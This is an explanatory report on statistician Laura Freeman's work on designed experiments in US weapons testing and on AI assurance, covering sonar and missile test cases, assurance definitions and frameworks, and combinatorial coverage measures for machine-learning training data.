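# Laura Freeman on testing and assuring AI for defense

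## Freeman's career and the case for designed experiments in weapons testing

Laura J. Freeman is a statistician and the deputy director of the Virginia Tech National Security Institute. She works in test and evaluation, which uses data from planned tests to judge what a system can do and where it fails. She argues, mostly with co-authors, that the US Department of Defense should plan its tests as scientific experiments and analyze the results with statistical models, because a few realistic-looking trials and an overall average can mislead soldiers about their own equipment. She first made this case about missiles, aircraft and sonar, and has extended it to AI since 2019. She helped define AI assurance as the process, applied throughout an AI system's life, of producing evidence that the system works as intended and is acceptable to use. She has also worked on ways to measure how well training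 data cover the conditions a system will meet.

### Career

Freeman earned all three of her degrees at Virginia Tech: a bachelor's in aerospace engineering in 2005, a master's in statistics in 2006 and a doctorate in statistics in 2010. Her thesis dealt with reliability data (records of how long things last before they fail) from designed experiments, in which the experimenter deliberately varies the conditions. As a student, she advised NASA on fatigue tests of carbon-fiber strands.

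In 2010 she joined the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which runs federally funded research centers that advise the Pentagon. According to her curriculum vitae, *Laura J. Freeman* (Freeman, 2022), she began as a research staff member, led the institute's work on test science from 2012 and became assistant director of its Operational Evaluation Division in 2014. Her main customer was the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the operational test office), which oversees operational testing for the Secretary of Defense. Between 2012 and 2017 that office provided $8.8 million for test science projects that she led. Much of the published case for her methods therefore comes from people the office paid to develop them.

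Sources differ on when she served as the office's acting senior technical adviser. Her CV lists 2017 to 2018, but Virginia Tech's 2022 announcement of her promotion and its staff directory, Virginia Tech National Security Institute's *Laura Freeman*, both date the role to 2018. A 2017 start seems the better guess, because the CV is her own record and more detailed.

Freeman moved to Virginia Tech in 2019, directed its research on intelligent systems and became the National Security Institute's first deputy director in 2022. The institute's directory and her Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) profile, *Laura Freeman*, still list her in that post, and the profile also lists her as a research professor of statistics. She has kept working for the operational test office, for instance as lead investigator on *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving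 Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024).

### How the Pentagon tests a weapon

The fullest plain-language statement of her position is *Informing the Warfighter*, a 2018 article in the magazine *Chance* that she wrote with Catherine Warner, then science adviser to the operational test office. It first describes the two stages of military testing. Developmental testing checks a system against its specification while engineers are still building it, including how reliable the engine is and how far the sensor can see. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do the mission with the system in realistic conditions. Freeman and Warner compare this to buying a family car. A developmental test would measure fuel economy and crash safety, while an operational test would find out whether the family can get to the beach and whether Dad can work the navigation system. US law requires operational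 testing before a weapon goes into full-rate production or reaches military users.

Realistic tests are worth their cost. One of their examples is a laser system that finds sea mines from a helicopter. During development, it performed acceptably in clear water off Panama City, in the Gulf of Mexico. For the operational test, the Navy chose murkier water, like that of the Persian Gulf. Everyone expected worse results, but performance fell much further than predicted, and the tactics guides based on the predictions turned out to be wrong. In another case, a radio link worked between two aircraft but often failed with four, the number that flies on a real mission.

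Cases like these are reasons to make tests realistic, but a test can be realistic without using statistics. Testers used to go no further than that. They staged a single combat scenario, repeated the one condition that the contract specified, changed one condition at a time, or let the two sides in an exercise do as they liked ("free play"). *Upgrading Statistical Methods for Testing and Evaluation*, a 1998 National Research Council review, concluded that defense testing was not taking full advantage of modern statistics. The operational test office issued guidance on designed experiments in 2010, the year Freeman arrived at IDA, and much of her work there was showing testers how to follow it.

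### What a designed experiment adds

Design of experiments means choosing in advance which combinations of conditions to test, so that a limited number of runs shows the effect of each condition. In *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques*, a briefing for testers, Freeman (2014) calls it "a structured and purposeful approach to test planning". Statisticians call each condition a factor and the settings it can take its levels. A run is one trial at one combination of levels.

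In an invented example, testers want to know how time of day (day or night), air clarity (clear or hazy) and target speed (slow or fast) affect the range at which a sensor spots a target. They can make at most 16 runs. The ranges measured in repeated runs under identical conditions have a standard deviation of σ.

In a full factorial design, the testers run all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, twice each. To estimate the effect of darkness, they subtract the average of the eight day runs from the average of the eight night runs. The effects of haze and speed cancel because both halves contain the same mix of them. The variance of that difference is σ²/8 + σ²/8 = σ²/4, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.5σ. The testers can then regroup the same 16 runs by haze, and then by speed, to estimate those two effects just as precisely.

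Suppose they instead change one factor at a time. They do four runs at a baseline (day, clear air, slow target), four at night with the rest unchanged, four in haze and four against a fast target, which also makes 16. But they estimate the effect of darkness by comparing four night runs with four baseline runs, so the estimate's variance is σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2 and its standard error is about 0.71σ. The other eight runs don't help estimate that effect. To match the factorial's precision, the testers would need eight runs in each of the four conditions, or 32 in all.

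The second plan's other defect is that no run combines darkness with haze, and repeating its four conditions would not fix that. If the sensor copes with either one alone but fails when both occur together, the testers will not find out. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, statisticians call it an interaction. The factorial design can estimate the interaction by comparing the effect of darkness in haze with its effect in clear air.

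Greater precision gives a test more statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose darkness shifts the detection range by 1.5σ, and the testers know σ and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The factorial design then has a power of about 85%, and the one-at-a-time plan about 56%.

The Navy's dispute over testing the long-range anti-ship missile (LRASM) shows how statistical power can inform the size of a test program. The Navy was considering cutting the number of test missiles by half. Each missile fired in a test is one fewer for the fleet, and each shot requires a safe range and several ships at sea. According to the Chance article, the test team first showed that the smaller plan left out target ranges and approach angles that could affect the missile's success. A computer simulation might fill those gaps, but only if live shots had validated it.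 The team therefore calculated the power of a comparison between live and simulated results. The full program could validate the simulation at an acceptable risk, but with half the shots, the team would have been too likely to overlook a real difference between the simulation and the missile. The team concluded that the original plan was the minimum.

Power only settles how many runs to make. DOT&E (2013), a memo on best practices, insists that where testers place the runs matters as much as how many there are. The plan for the F-35 fighter, on which Freeman worked, is mostly an exercise in placement. The aircraft comes in three variants and flies nine core missions, by day and night, against many kinds of threat. The planners sorted the threats into categories and matched each category to the missions where it mattered. They planned to test the radar against moving ground targets in only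 two missions and to draw inferences from those for the rest. They also treated the variant as one more factor, so that flights by one version could inform judgments about the others. The whole plan came to 110 trials. That is a large test, but it is small next to the number of possible combinations. (The trials still lay ahead when the article appeared, so it can vouch for the plan's coverage and not for its results.)

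The main complaint of *Taking the Next Step* (2014), by Bram Lillard and his IDA colleague Freeman, is that a good design is wasted if the analyst then reports a single average. Their example is a system that has to keep a lock on a moving target. The test varied three factors, which were time of day (day or night), target size and target speed, and produced 168 data points. Averages for each factor separately suggested that the system held its lock more than three-quarters of the time in every condition. Lillard and Freeman then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of success from all the factors together. It showed an interaction between time of day and target size, and very poor performance against large, fast targets at night. A crew with only the averages would not know about this weakness, and an enemy who learned of it could exploit it.

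Both analyses in this example used the same 168 trials, so it is evidence for better analysis more than for better design. A plain table of all eight combinations would probably have exposed the weak spot too. The regression adds a test of whether the pattern could be chance, and tighter estimates where data are thin. Freeman, Lillard and three other colleagues present design and analysis together in a 2018 chapter, "Testing Defense Systems." According to the summary in IDA's *Test Science Research Document Library*, weapons differ so much that testers need a structured but flexible process, and the chapter uses case studies to show this.

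### A real case: submarine sonar

The clearest real demonstration is a test of the sonar system on US submarines. Freeman wrote an IDA document on the test's design in 2014 with George Khoury and Justace Clutter. *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests* (Khoury, Clutter and Lillard, 2015) reported the results.

The Navy updates the software of this system every other year, and each version is supposed to help operators notice an enemy submarine sooner. The usual test sent two submarines to sea to hunt each other. In a decade of such tests, no version had shown a statistically significant improvement. No sea test compared two versions side by side, and the target and the ocean changed from one test to the next, which made improvements hard to detect.

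IDA proposed adding a laboratory test. Submarines can record the raw signals from their sonar before any software processes them, so the laboratory could play the same encounter through the old version and the new one. Fleet operators sat at a mock-up of the sonar console and declared when they detected the target. The design had five factors:

- software version (old or new)
- target type (nuclear or diesel-electric submarine)
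- target noise (loud or quiet)
- which of two sonar arrays supplied the signal
- the operator's proficiency, on a scale from 1 to 20

The test had 120 runs, 72 on the new software and 48 on the old. Some used blank recordings to catch false alarms. Switching versions took about 12 hours, so the planners grouped the runs to limit the number of switches. They picked operators at random and recorded each one's proficiency rather than controlling for it in the design.

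In some runs, the operator had not found the target when the recording ended. Dropping those runs would have made the system look better than it was, so the analysts used censoring, which treats each one as a detection time longer than the recording. They then modeled the logarithm of detection time. The coefficient for software version was 0.307. If the two versions are coded as +1 and −1, which the published figures imply, they differ by 0.614 on the log scale. Since e^−0.614 is about 0.54, the median detection time was 46% shorter with the new software. Khoury and colleagues give an 80% confidence interval, which corresponds to a reduction of 30% to 58%. Eighty percent is a lenient standard, but the estimate is about three standard errors from zero and would meet a stricter one. The improvement did not depend on the target or the array.

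This was the first statistically significant gain that operational testing had found for the system. Its value at sea is less certain, because the laboratory could process only one array at a time, whereas a submarine uses all of them together, and because detection time is only one part of hunting a submarine. Khoury and colleagues present the method as a complement to sea trials. The Navy seems to have agreed, since DOT&E later reported that it was comparing the next version in the laboratory the same way, with tests at sea to follow.

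### Few runs, free play and the wrong question

Most programs don't have the resources for 120 runs, and Lillard and Freeman admit that few operational tests could collect the 168 data points in their own tracking example. They recommend recording a continuous measure, such as how long the system held its lock, because a pass or fail result gives little information and a continuous measure can cut the size of a test by half or more. The tracking test could have been far smaller if its equipment had timed the locks accurately. They also advise testers to use scarce runs for new conditions instead of repeating old ones, since a statistical model can pool information across conditions.

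Another reply is to borrow data from earlier tests. Freeman and colleagues did this for the reliability of the Stryker, an Army armored vehicle, and Krometis, in *Integrated Test & Evaluation*, describes later work with her on merging developmental and operational results. The analyst uses Bayesian statistics to start from an estimate based on earlier evidence and update it with the new runs. This can save a great deal of testing, but the starting estimate can mislead. An analyst who had relied on the clear-water results for the mine-detecting laser would have started from a badly wrong estimate. Borrowed data help only to the extent that the earlier conditions resemble the later ones, which someone has to check.

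Another objection is that controlling the conditions makes a test less realistic. Real enemies do not follow a test matrix, and in a free-play exercise units can surprise each other. The Chance article grants that the older methods produced realistic tests, and that people, weather and the course of a mission bring in variation that nobody can control. It recommends varying the important factors on purpose and leaving the rest of the mission alone. The sonar test shows that testers can also record a factor and account for it afterward. Free play can still produce useful data. IDA lists a 2018 study by Benjamin Ashwell, Lillard and Khoury that drew tactical lessons for the Navy from free-play gunnery by measuring the time taken to kill the target instead of counting hits and misses. That success somewhat weakens the case against free play. The remaining problem is that an exercise without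 a plan may never produce some combinations of conditions, such as a large, fast target at night, and no later analysis can supply the missing runs.

Freeman helped write the strongest objection. In *On scoping a test that addresses the wrong objective*, Johnson, Medlin, Freeman and James Simpson (2019) warn that a test can have excellent power and still address the wrong question. Statisticians call a right answer to the wrong question a Type III error.

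Their example is a military vehicle that has to survive mines. The program wants to know whether damage differs between any two of six spots under the hull or between two variants of the mine, and whether the effect of the variant depends on the spot. It can run 24 blasts, two for each combination of spot and variant. The test measures how far the armor plate bends. The planner wants to detect a difference of 1 inch, against a scatter of 0.5 inches, and finds that the power to detect a difference between spots is only 38%. The planner then replaces the single six-level factor for spot with two factors, side (left or right) and position (front, middle or back). The power rises to at least 89% for every effect, and the program approves the plan.

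The vehicle still takes 24 blasts, four at each of the same six spots, but the comparison has changed. Pooling left and right gives each position eight blasts, and pooling the positions gives each side twelve. Bigger groups have steadier averages, so differences between them are easier to detect. But the program's question was whether any two of the six spots differ, not whether the left side differs from the right, and pooling would average a weak plate at the left front with sturdier ones. In IDA's *Welch Award 2019* (2019), the planner shows the power figures to a room of engineers, managers and officers without mentioning what the tests compare.

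This matters for Freeman's wider program because the Pentagon asks for power partly as a result of work like hers. Lillard and Freeman had already written that no statistical technique can rescue a test with the wrong goals, and that power for a single hypothesis is generally a poor way to size an operational test. The mine example shows how easily a well-intentioned planner using standard software can still go wrong. Johnson, Medlin, Freeman and Simpson recommend keeping the six spots and paying for more blasts. By the same power formula, 48 blasts would raise power to a little over 80%. If the program cannot afford that, it can decide openly that comparing sides and positions is enough, in which case the cheaper design is a legitimate saving.

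## What AI assurance means and how to organize it

When Freeman helped test missiles and sonar, the main question was whether the equipment worked. For AI, she and her co-authors also want evidence on other points, such as whether the system is fair and whether an ordinary person can understand its output. Their full definition of AI assurance comes from *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021). Feras Batarseh, a computer engineer at Virginia Tech, designed the study and led the writing. Chih-Hao Huang of George Mason University gathered the papers and built the tables, and Freeman reviewed the manuscript and advised.

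### The definition, clause by clause

Batarseh and colleagues distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably. Verification checks whether the product of a development phase meets the conditions set at the start of that phase. Validation checks whether the system satisfies its specified requirements. In *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance*, Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh (2021) define validation more simply as building the right system and verification as building the system right. Testing includes both. Assurance includes all three and more, because AI learns, whereas conventional software follows preset instructions.

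The survey also contains the mistaken claim that the word "assurance" has rarely applied to conventional software. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) trace the term to software assurance and quality assurance in *The AI Assurance Landscape*, a report from the research organization MITRE, citing Freeman's paper with Rahman and Batarseh for the point.

The definition describes a process, applied at every stage of engineering, that ensures an AI system's outcomes have eight qualities. "Ensures" is too strong, since such a process can produce evidence but not a guarantee. Some of the qualities can also be measured much more fully than others. In an invented example, an Army brigade wants software that searches drone video for armored vehicles and flags them for an analyst, who decides what to do.

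Once someone has written the requirements, testers can measure whether the outcomes are "valid" and "verified", for example by counting how many vehicles the software finds in test footage. They can partly measure whether the software is "unbiased in its learning" by comparing how many vehicles it misses in desert and in forest, but someone has to choose which conditions to compare. Batarseh and colleagues warn that this sort of bias does not depend on sample size. If all the training footage shows desert, adding more desert footage will not help the software find vehicles in a forest.

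"Data-driven" is an odd item because it describes a type of system, not a quality of its results. Many of the methods in the survey are for expert systems, which follow handwritten rules. Read literally, the definition would exclude those systems, although the survey describes it as generic.

The other clauses need an outside standard. Testers could check whether the software is "explainable to a layman" by showing people its explanations and asking them to predict when the software will be wrong. They would still have to decide which people to ask and what score counts as a pass. Batarseh and colleagues concede that explainability is relative and subjective, and they suggest letting users help define it. An explanation that suits the brigade's analyst, who is not a layman, might mean nothing to someone who is.

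No measurement can settle whether the software is "ethical in the context of its deployment." The brigade would need to apply the laws of war and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. According to the survey, such judgments require experts from other fields. "Fair to its users" leaves out the people on the ground in front of the camera, who have the most at stake. Freeman's paper with Rahman and Batarseh instead ties fairness to whether the output reflects the whole population. Whether the software is "trustworthy" depends mostly on the other criteria in the definition. The definition omits safety and security, which would come first for most weapons.

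### Scoring more than 200 methods

The survey covers work from 1985 to 2021 in journals, conference proceedings, books, dissertations and industry papers. The search used the words "assurance," "validation," "verification" and "testing" across subareas of AI from expert systems to deep learning, and found more than 200 papers with relevant methods. Expert systems dominated until the early 1990s, and methods for large datasets and for explaining a model's output became dominant in the 2010s.

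They then scored each paper by giving it one point for every "yes" on ten metrics:

- The method is specific to AI.
- The paper describes it formally.
- The authors report successful results.
- A large dataset for testing comes with it.
- It can work on large, real-world systems.
- The authors declare that they achieved an assured AI system.
- It has no obvious limitations.
- It generalizes to other AI systems.
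- It has a real-world application.
- The authors compare it with other methods.

Two of these metrics, reported results and declared success, give authors points for saying that their method worked. The two agree in about nine out of ten rows in the survey's appendix, so a claim of success is usually worth two points. The point for having no obvious limitations is also a problem, because authors who explain their method's limits may lose it while less candid authors keep it.

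Papers that describe problems instead of solving them cannot score well. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence gets 3 out of 10, as does *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A theology thesis on validating consciousness in machines gets 7 out of 10.

It is also unclear how consistent the scores are. One article, on explainable AI for 6G networks, appears twice in the reference list, with scores of 8 and 5. The table gives the two entries different venues, so a mixed-up citation may explain the gap. The usual check is to have two people score the same papers independently, but Batarseh and colleagues do not report doing this. They offer the score as a guide to useful reference papers, and it has some value for that because high-scoring papers tend to include data, an application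 and a comparison, but it does not measure how well a method provides assurance.

The survey's forecast is weaker still. The survey fits trend lines for 11 subareas and predicts continued growth, but none of the trends is statistically significant. The lowest p-value (the probability of seeing a trend at least that strong if there were really none) is 0.15, for reinforcement learning, and the usual cutoff is 0.05. For explainable AI, where the survey reports a recent spike, it is 0.44. Such a test can easily miss real growth in a short, uneven series, so these results are not evidence against growth. The survey lists six papers from 2010 and about 60 from 2020. But it also reports that AI preprints of all kinds increased more than twenty-fold between 2010 and 2019, so assurance may not have grown faster than the rest of the field.

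From the methods that scored 8 or more, Batarseh and colleagues draw five recommendations:

1. Check the quality of the data as well as the outcomes.
2. Design each assurance method for one goal and one subarea of AI.
3. Follow a set procedure instead of waiting for visible problems.
4. Automate the checks, to reduce human error.
5. Involve users at each stage, especially in fields such as healthcare where they are experts but not engineers.

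The scores give the second recommendation only mixed support. Of the 38 methods with 8 points or more, 27 lack the point for generality, which fits the recommendation. But nine of the 16 methods with 9 or 10 points have it, and the table classes one of the two methods with perfect scores as generic. Automation, the fourth recommendation, carries the risk shown in the mine-blast example, that software can compute a correct answer to the wrong question.

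The survey's roadmap reflects the same preference for specific methods. It sorts assurance work in a three-dimensional grid by domain, subarea and goal. The brigade's software would fall under defense, computer vision and, say, safety. Separating the work this way is reasonable, because a method for checking revenue forecasts may not suit a weapon.

### Six steps

Freeman and colleagues turn the definition into a six-step procedure: define, measure, characterize and add context, plan strategy, execute and analyze, and monitor and improve. The procedure resembles DMAIC (define, measure, analyze, improve, control), a cycle manufacturers use to improve quality, and the paper cites a guide to DMAIC.

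To define the system, the brigade would answer questions about five things. The domain is defense, and the mission context is finding enemy armor early. The type of AI is computer vision, which the brigade wants because its analysts cannot watch all the video. The software also has to fit what engineers already know, such as how much detail a camera can resolve from a given height. Finally, the brigade has to name its goals, perhaps safety and security first and then explanations the analyst can use.

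The next step is to measure the algorithm's performance, security, trustworthiness, explainability and ethicality. Even performance, the easiest of these to measure, can look better than it is. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 video frames contain an armored vehicle, and the software flags 90% of those frames and 2% of the other 9,980. That makes 18 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 is real. Yet the software classifies about 98% of all frames correctly. A useless program that never flagged anything would classify 99.8% of them correctly.

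Context determines which of these figures matters. A missed tank could get people killed. A false alarm wastes only a few seconds, but after 200 of them the analyst might start ignoring the alerts. Freeman and colleagues make the same point about domains, noting that an error that hardly matters in a revenue forecast could be disastrous in a surgical robot or a bomber. They also distinguish between cases where the right answers are fully known, partly known or unknown. Testers know where every vehicle is on a test range, but nobody knows this over a battlefield, so misses there are much harder to count.

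Freeman's earlier work fits most naturally into planning a strategy. The testers could design an experiment with season, altitude and camouflage as factors, and set the passing scores before they see any results. They would then fly the drone and analyze the data, which might show that most misses occur when snow and camouflage netting are both present. The brigade could gather more training footage, or use the software only within its operating envelope, the range of conditions where there is evidence that it performs acceptably.

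The last step continues after the software reaches the troops. Test programs have traditionally ended at that point, but Freeman and colleagues argue that AI adds to the need to keep testing. For example, if the enemy repaints its vehicles and engineers retrain the model in response, the old measurements no longer apply and the brigade has to measure again.

None of the six steps is named as a decision on whether to accept the system. The survey lists a related question, when to stop testing, among the field's unsolved philosophical problems. A brigade could follow all six steps carefully and still not know whether it had enough evidence to use the software.

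### The book and the search for consensus

Batarseh and Freeman (2022) edited *AI Assurance*, a 600-page collection meant to give researchers, practitioners and policymakers methods for testing AI systems. Its 16 chapters are in three parts: foundations, such as ethics, bias and explainability; methods, including outlier detection and causal inference; and applications in economic policy, healthcare, engineering, farming and public policy. The editors' *Call for Book Chapters* listed defense as a possible topic, but no chapter title mentions it. The publisher's contents list does not name the chapter authors, so it does not show which chapters Freeman helped write. *An introduction to AI assurance*, the opening chapter, is close to her testing work. It argues that an algorithm's performance depends on its task, the domain where it operates and how both change over time.

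The list of qualities kept changing. The call for chapters used the words "valid, explainable, fair, and ethical" for AI, and the published subtitle has "trustworthy" and "safe" in place of "valid" and "fair." In the same year, *Enabling AI Adoption through Assurance* (Chandrasekaran, Batarseh and colleagues, 2022), a conference tutorial that Freeman co-wrote, set six goals: explainable, trustworthy, safe, secure, fair and ethical. These fill the gap that the 2021 definition left on safety and security, but they also enlarge the survey's grid. Six goals, the seven subareas listed in Freeman's paper with Rahman and Batarseh and, say, ten domains would make 420 cells, roughly twice the number of methods the survey found.

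*The Path to Consensus on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (2022), a short magazine article, takes a narrower approach. Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues wrote it with three researchers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. They propose to formalize assurance by quantifying capabilities and risks along six dimensions: data quality, algorithm performance, statistical considerations, trustworthiness, security and explainability. The abstract does not list fairness or ethics, which makes the program easier to carry out but leaves out some of the harder parts of the 2021 definition.

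There was still no consensus on the definition of AI assurance in 2024. Ward and colleagues reviewed about 50 documents with assurance schemes and found many cases where definitions conflicted or were missing. They sorted the contents into 11 categories and 66 specific needs. They cite both 2021 papers among their sources for the generally accepted goals of assurance, but built their own scheme from other frameworks that they judged most comprehensive. MITRE defines assurance as a process for finding, assessing and managing risk so that a system benefits the people it affects. According to *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation instead saw the purpose of assurance as building justified trust, meaning reliance that matches the evidence.

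### Claims, evidence and guards

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. Developers state this as a top-level claim and break it into smaller ones. For each claim, they build an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The work has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it after fielding. A system leaves the second phase only after the relevant stakeholders accept its top-level case.

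For the drone software, one claim might be that it finds nine in ten vehicles under stated conditions, and another that an enemy cannot hide a tank by sticking a printed pattern on it. Separate offices that each test their own part can easily overlook the second kind of claim. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security testers look only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board checks only its mechanical reliability. The robot could pass both reviews even though doctored sensor input can make it move dangerously.

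This approach is easier to apply than the 2021 definition. Few systems could be "unbiased," but an official can decide whether the remaining bias is an acceptable risk. The approach still needs outside standards, because Kapusta and colleagues set no thresholds for performance or risk and leave developers to establish the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence. Lenient criteria would produce a tidy case for a poor system. The six steps and the claims framework could work together, with designed tests supplying much of the evidence for the claims. The framework cites none of Freeman's papers, but it draws heavily on MITRE's work, which does cite her.

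Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) disagree on a more basic point in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, wrote a NASA report on assurance for AI software in 1988. He and Robin Bloomfield argue that classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, which is not feasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that engineers can understand fully. For example, an AI system might fly a drone, with conventional navigation software taking over if the drone leaves its permitted airspace.

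Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why testing alone cannot be enough for the most dangerous systems. A critical failure in an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of surviving another *n* hours. Testers would therefore need about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and even with 1,000 copies running at once the test would take more than a century. Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they understand their systems well enough to be confident, before testing, that no serious faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can have such confidence in a system that learns.

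The objection is weaker when a modest failure rate is acceptable. If the drone software misses each vehicle independently with probability *p*, the chance that it finds *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 10%, testers need 0.9ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 29 vehicles without a miss. They would need more vehicles if they allowed some misses or wanted separate results for snow and forest, but the Army could still run such a test.

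Guards also have limits, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. Simple software can detect when a drone has left its airspace, but it cannot detect that the vision model has overlooked a tank, because it would have to recognize tanks itself. The analyst is also a weak guard, because someone who looks only at flagged frames can reject false alarms but will never see what the model missed. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that many systems need both guards and some evidence about the AI itself. For the brigade, most of that evidence would have to come from testing the model.

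## Testing systems that learn, before and after fielding

By Bloomfield and Rushby's argument, the brigade depends on tests of the model itself. Freeman had already considered what such tests would require. In *Test and Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a four-page article for systems engineers, she argued that machine learning strains the traditional methods, and that testers need to understand how a system fails and how to limit the damage. *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* (2023), which Freeman and Wach wrote with four colleagues, reports that the 2020 article proposes ten themes for how testing must change, including a risk-based framework.

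Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, explain more fully why a model that learns from data is hard to test. Engineers write down what conventional software should do, and if the code hasn't changed, the software will still pass the tests it passed before. A learned model takes its requirements implicitly from its training data, so there may be no list of the conditions it should handle. Changing the data can change the model's behavior even if the code stays the same. Some models, especially generative ones, also choose at random among possible outputs, so they can pass a test once and fail it the next time.

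Machine learning developers usually set aside some data before training and score the model on it afterward. Tyler Cody, in *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems*, points out that this may show the learning algorithm works, but not that the model will perform well in operation. The held-out data come from the same source as the training data. For the mine-detecting laser, this check would have been like running more tests in the clear water off Panama City.

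Testing also has to continue after fielding. One reason to buy AI is that it can adapt to conditions nobody met during development, and no earlier test can cover them all. Lanus and Freeman add that the surroundings change, the meaning of concepts can change, and engineers update models far more often than they update other software. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which Freeman co-wrote, therefore treats maintenance as a stage of testing, after work on the component and its integration.

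### Counting combinations

If the training data stand in for requirements, testers need a way to describe what the data contain. One measure is combinatorial coverage, the share of possible combinations of condition values, taken two or more at a time, that appear in a dataset. The idea comes from software testing, where most faults involve only two to four components, so testers can find most of them without testing every combination.

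Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted it to compare the data a model learned from with the data it will meet. Their co-authors were Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker of NIST. For combinations of *t* values, the coverage of a dataset *D* is

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Uₜ is the set of all possible combinations, Dₜ is the set that appears in *D*, and the bars count the members of each. The set-difference measure compares a source *S*, such as the training data, with a target *T*, such as the deployment data:

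SDCCₜ(T ∖ S) = |Tₜ ∖ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

This is the share of the target's combinations that are missing from the source. A value of 0 means training included all of them, and 1 means it included none.

In an invented example, a camera system works by day or night, under a clear or cloudy sky, over land or sea. These three factors can be paired in three ways, each with four possible pairs of values, for 12 pairs of values in total. Engineers train the model on day-clear-land, day-clear-sea and night-clear-land conditions. The Navy then uses it in day-clear-sea and night-clear-sea conditions.

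| Factors | Pairs in training | Pairs in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sky | day-clear, night-clear | day-clear, night-clear |
| Time and surface | day-land, day-sea, night-land | day-sea, night-sea |
| Sky and surface | clear-land, clear-sea | clear-sea |

The training data cover 7 of the 12 pairs, or 58%. One of the five deployment pairs, night and sea, is missing from training, so the set difference is 1/5, or 20%. Counting each factor separately would not reveal this gap, because the training data include both night images and sea images.

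The 20% does not predict the error rate. If nine in ten missions take place at night, nine in ten will involve the missing pair. Training data can also include every pair and still miss some triples. Four conditions (day-clear-land, day-cloudy-sea, night-clear-sea and night-cloudy-land) cover all 12 pairs, but a model trained only on them would never have seen a cloudy night at sea.

### Planes in California

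The published experiment used satellite images of California, some of which showed aircraft. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides that Lanus and Freeman co-wrote, gives the details. The team trained a model on about 22,000 images from Southern California and tested it on about 10,000 from Northern California. They described each image by 12 color statistics, such as average redness and the variance of brightness, and sorted the values of each statistic into three bins. They then counted only the pairs that join one of these binned values to the label "plane" or "no plane," which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs.

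The southern images covered 60 of the 72 pairs (83%) and the northern images covered 67 (93%). Eight of the 67 northern pairs were missing from the south, a set difference of 12%, while only one of the 60 southern pairs was missing from the north (2%). Performance matched this pattern. The model trained in the south reached about 93% accuracy in the north, five points below the team's target, while a model trained in the north lost no accuracy in the south.

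All eight missing pairs involved planes, four in images with low average color or brightness and four in images where color or brightness varied a lot. This is useful to an engineer, who can look for dark images with planes in them. But it is weak evidence that the measure predicts performance, because two datasets can be ordered in only two ways, and chance alone would produce the right order half the time.

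The team also tried to repair the model by adding 157 northern images to its training data, chosen because they contained combinations of five values that the southern images lacked. Accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 97%, compared with 95% when the team added the same number of images at random. But the chosen images were probably harder than average, so removing them from the test probably made it easier. If the model would have misread all 157, their removal alone would add about 1.5 points, so the easier test might explain much of the two-point advantage.

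### Does a gap in coverage predict failure?

Cody, Lanus and colleagues, including Freeman, ran a more demanding experiment on handwritten digits in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on digits rotated 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map produced by a second network that compresses images.

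| Rotation | Accuracy | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Upright pairs missing from rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

Cody and colleagues report that coverage correlates with error, and the last column does rise steadily as accuracy falls. But the other set difference, the share of new combinations missing from the training data, barely changes. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model would naturally use this second measure, yet it was almost the same for a network that read 95% of the digits correctly as for one that read 17%.

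The measure was better at identifying individual hard images. At 30 degrees, the network correctly read 76% of the digits whose pairs all appeared in training and 51% of those with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. A tester could use the measure to assemble a deliberately hard test. But the network can still fail on images that the measure counts as covered, and at 45 degrees it misread about half of them.

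Coverage and error had no correlation unless the factors included map position, the only one sensitive to rotation. Cody and colleagues knew to add such a factor because they were rotating the images, but a tester preparing for a real deployment may not know what will change.

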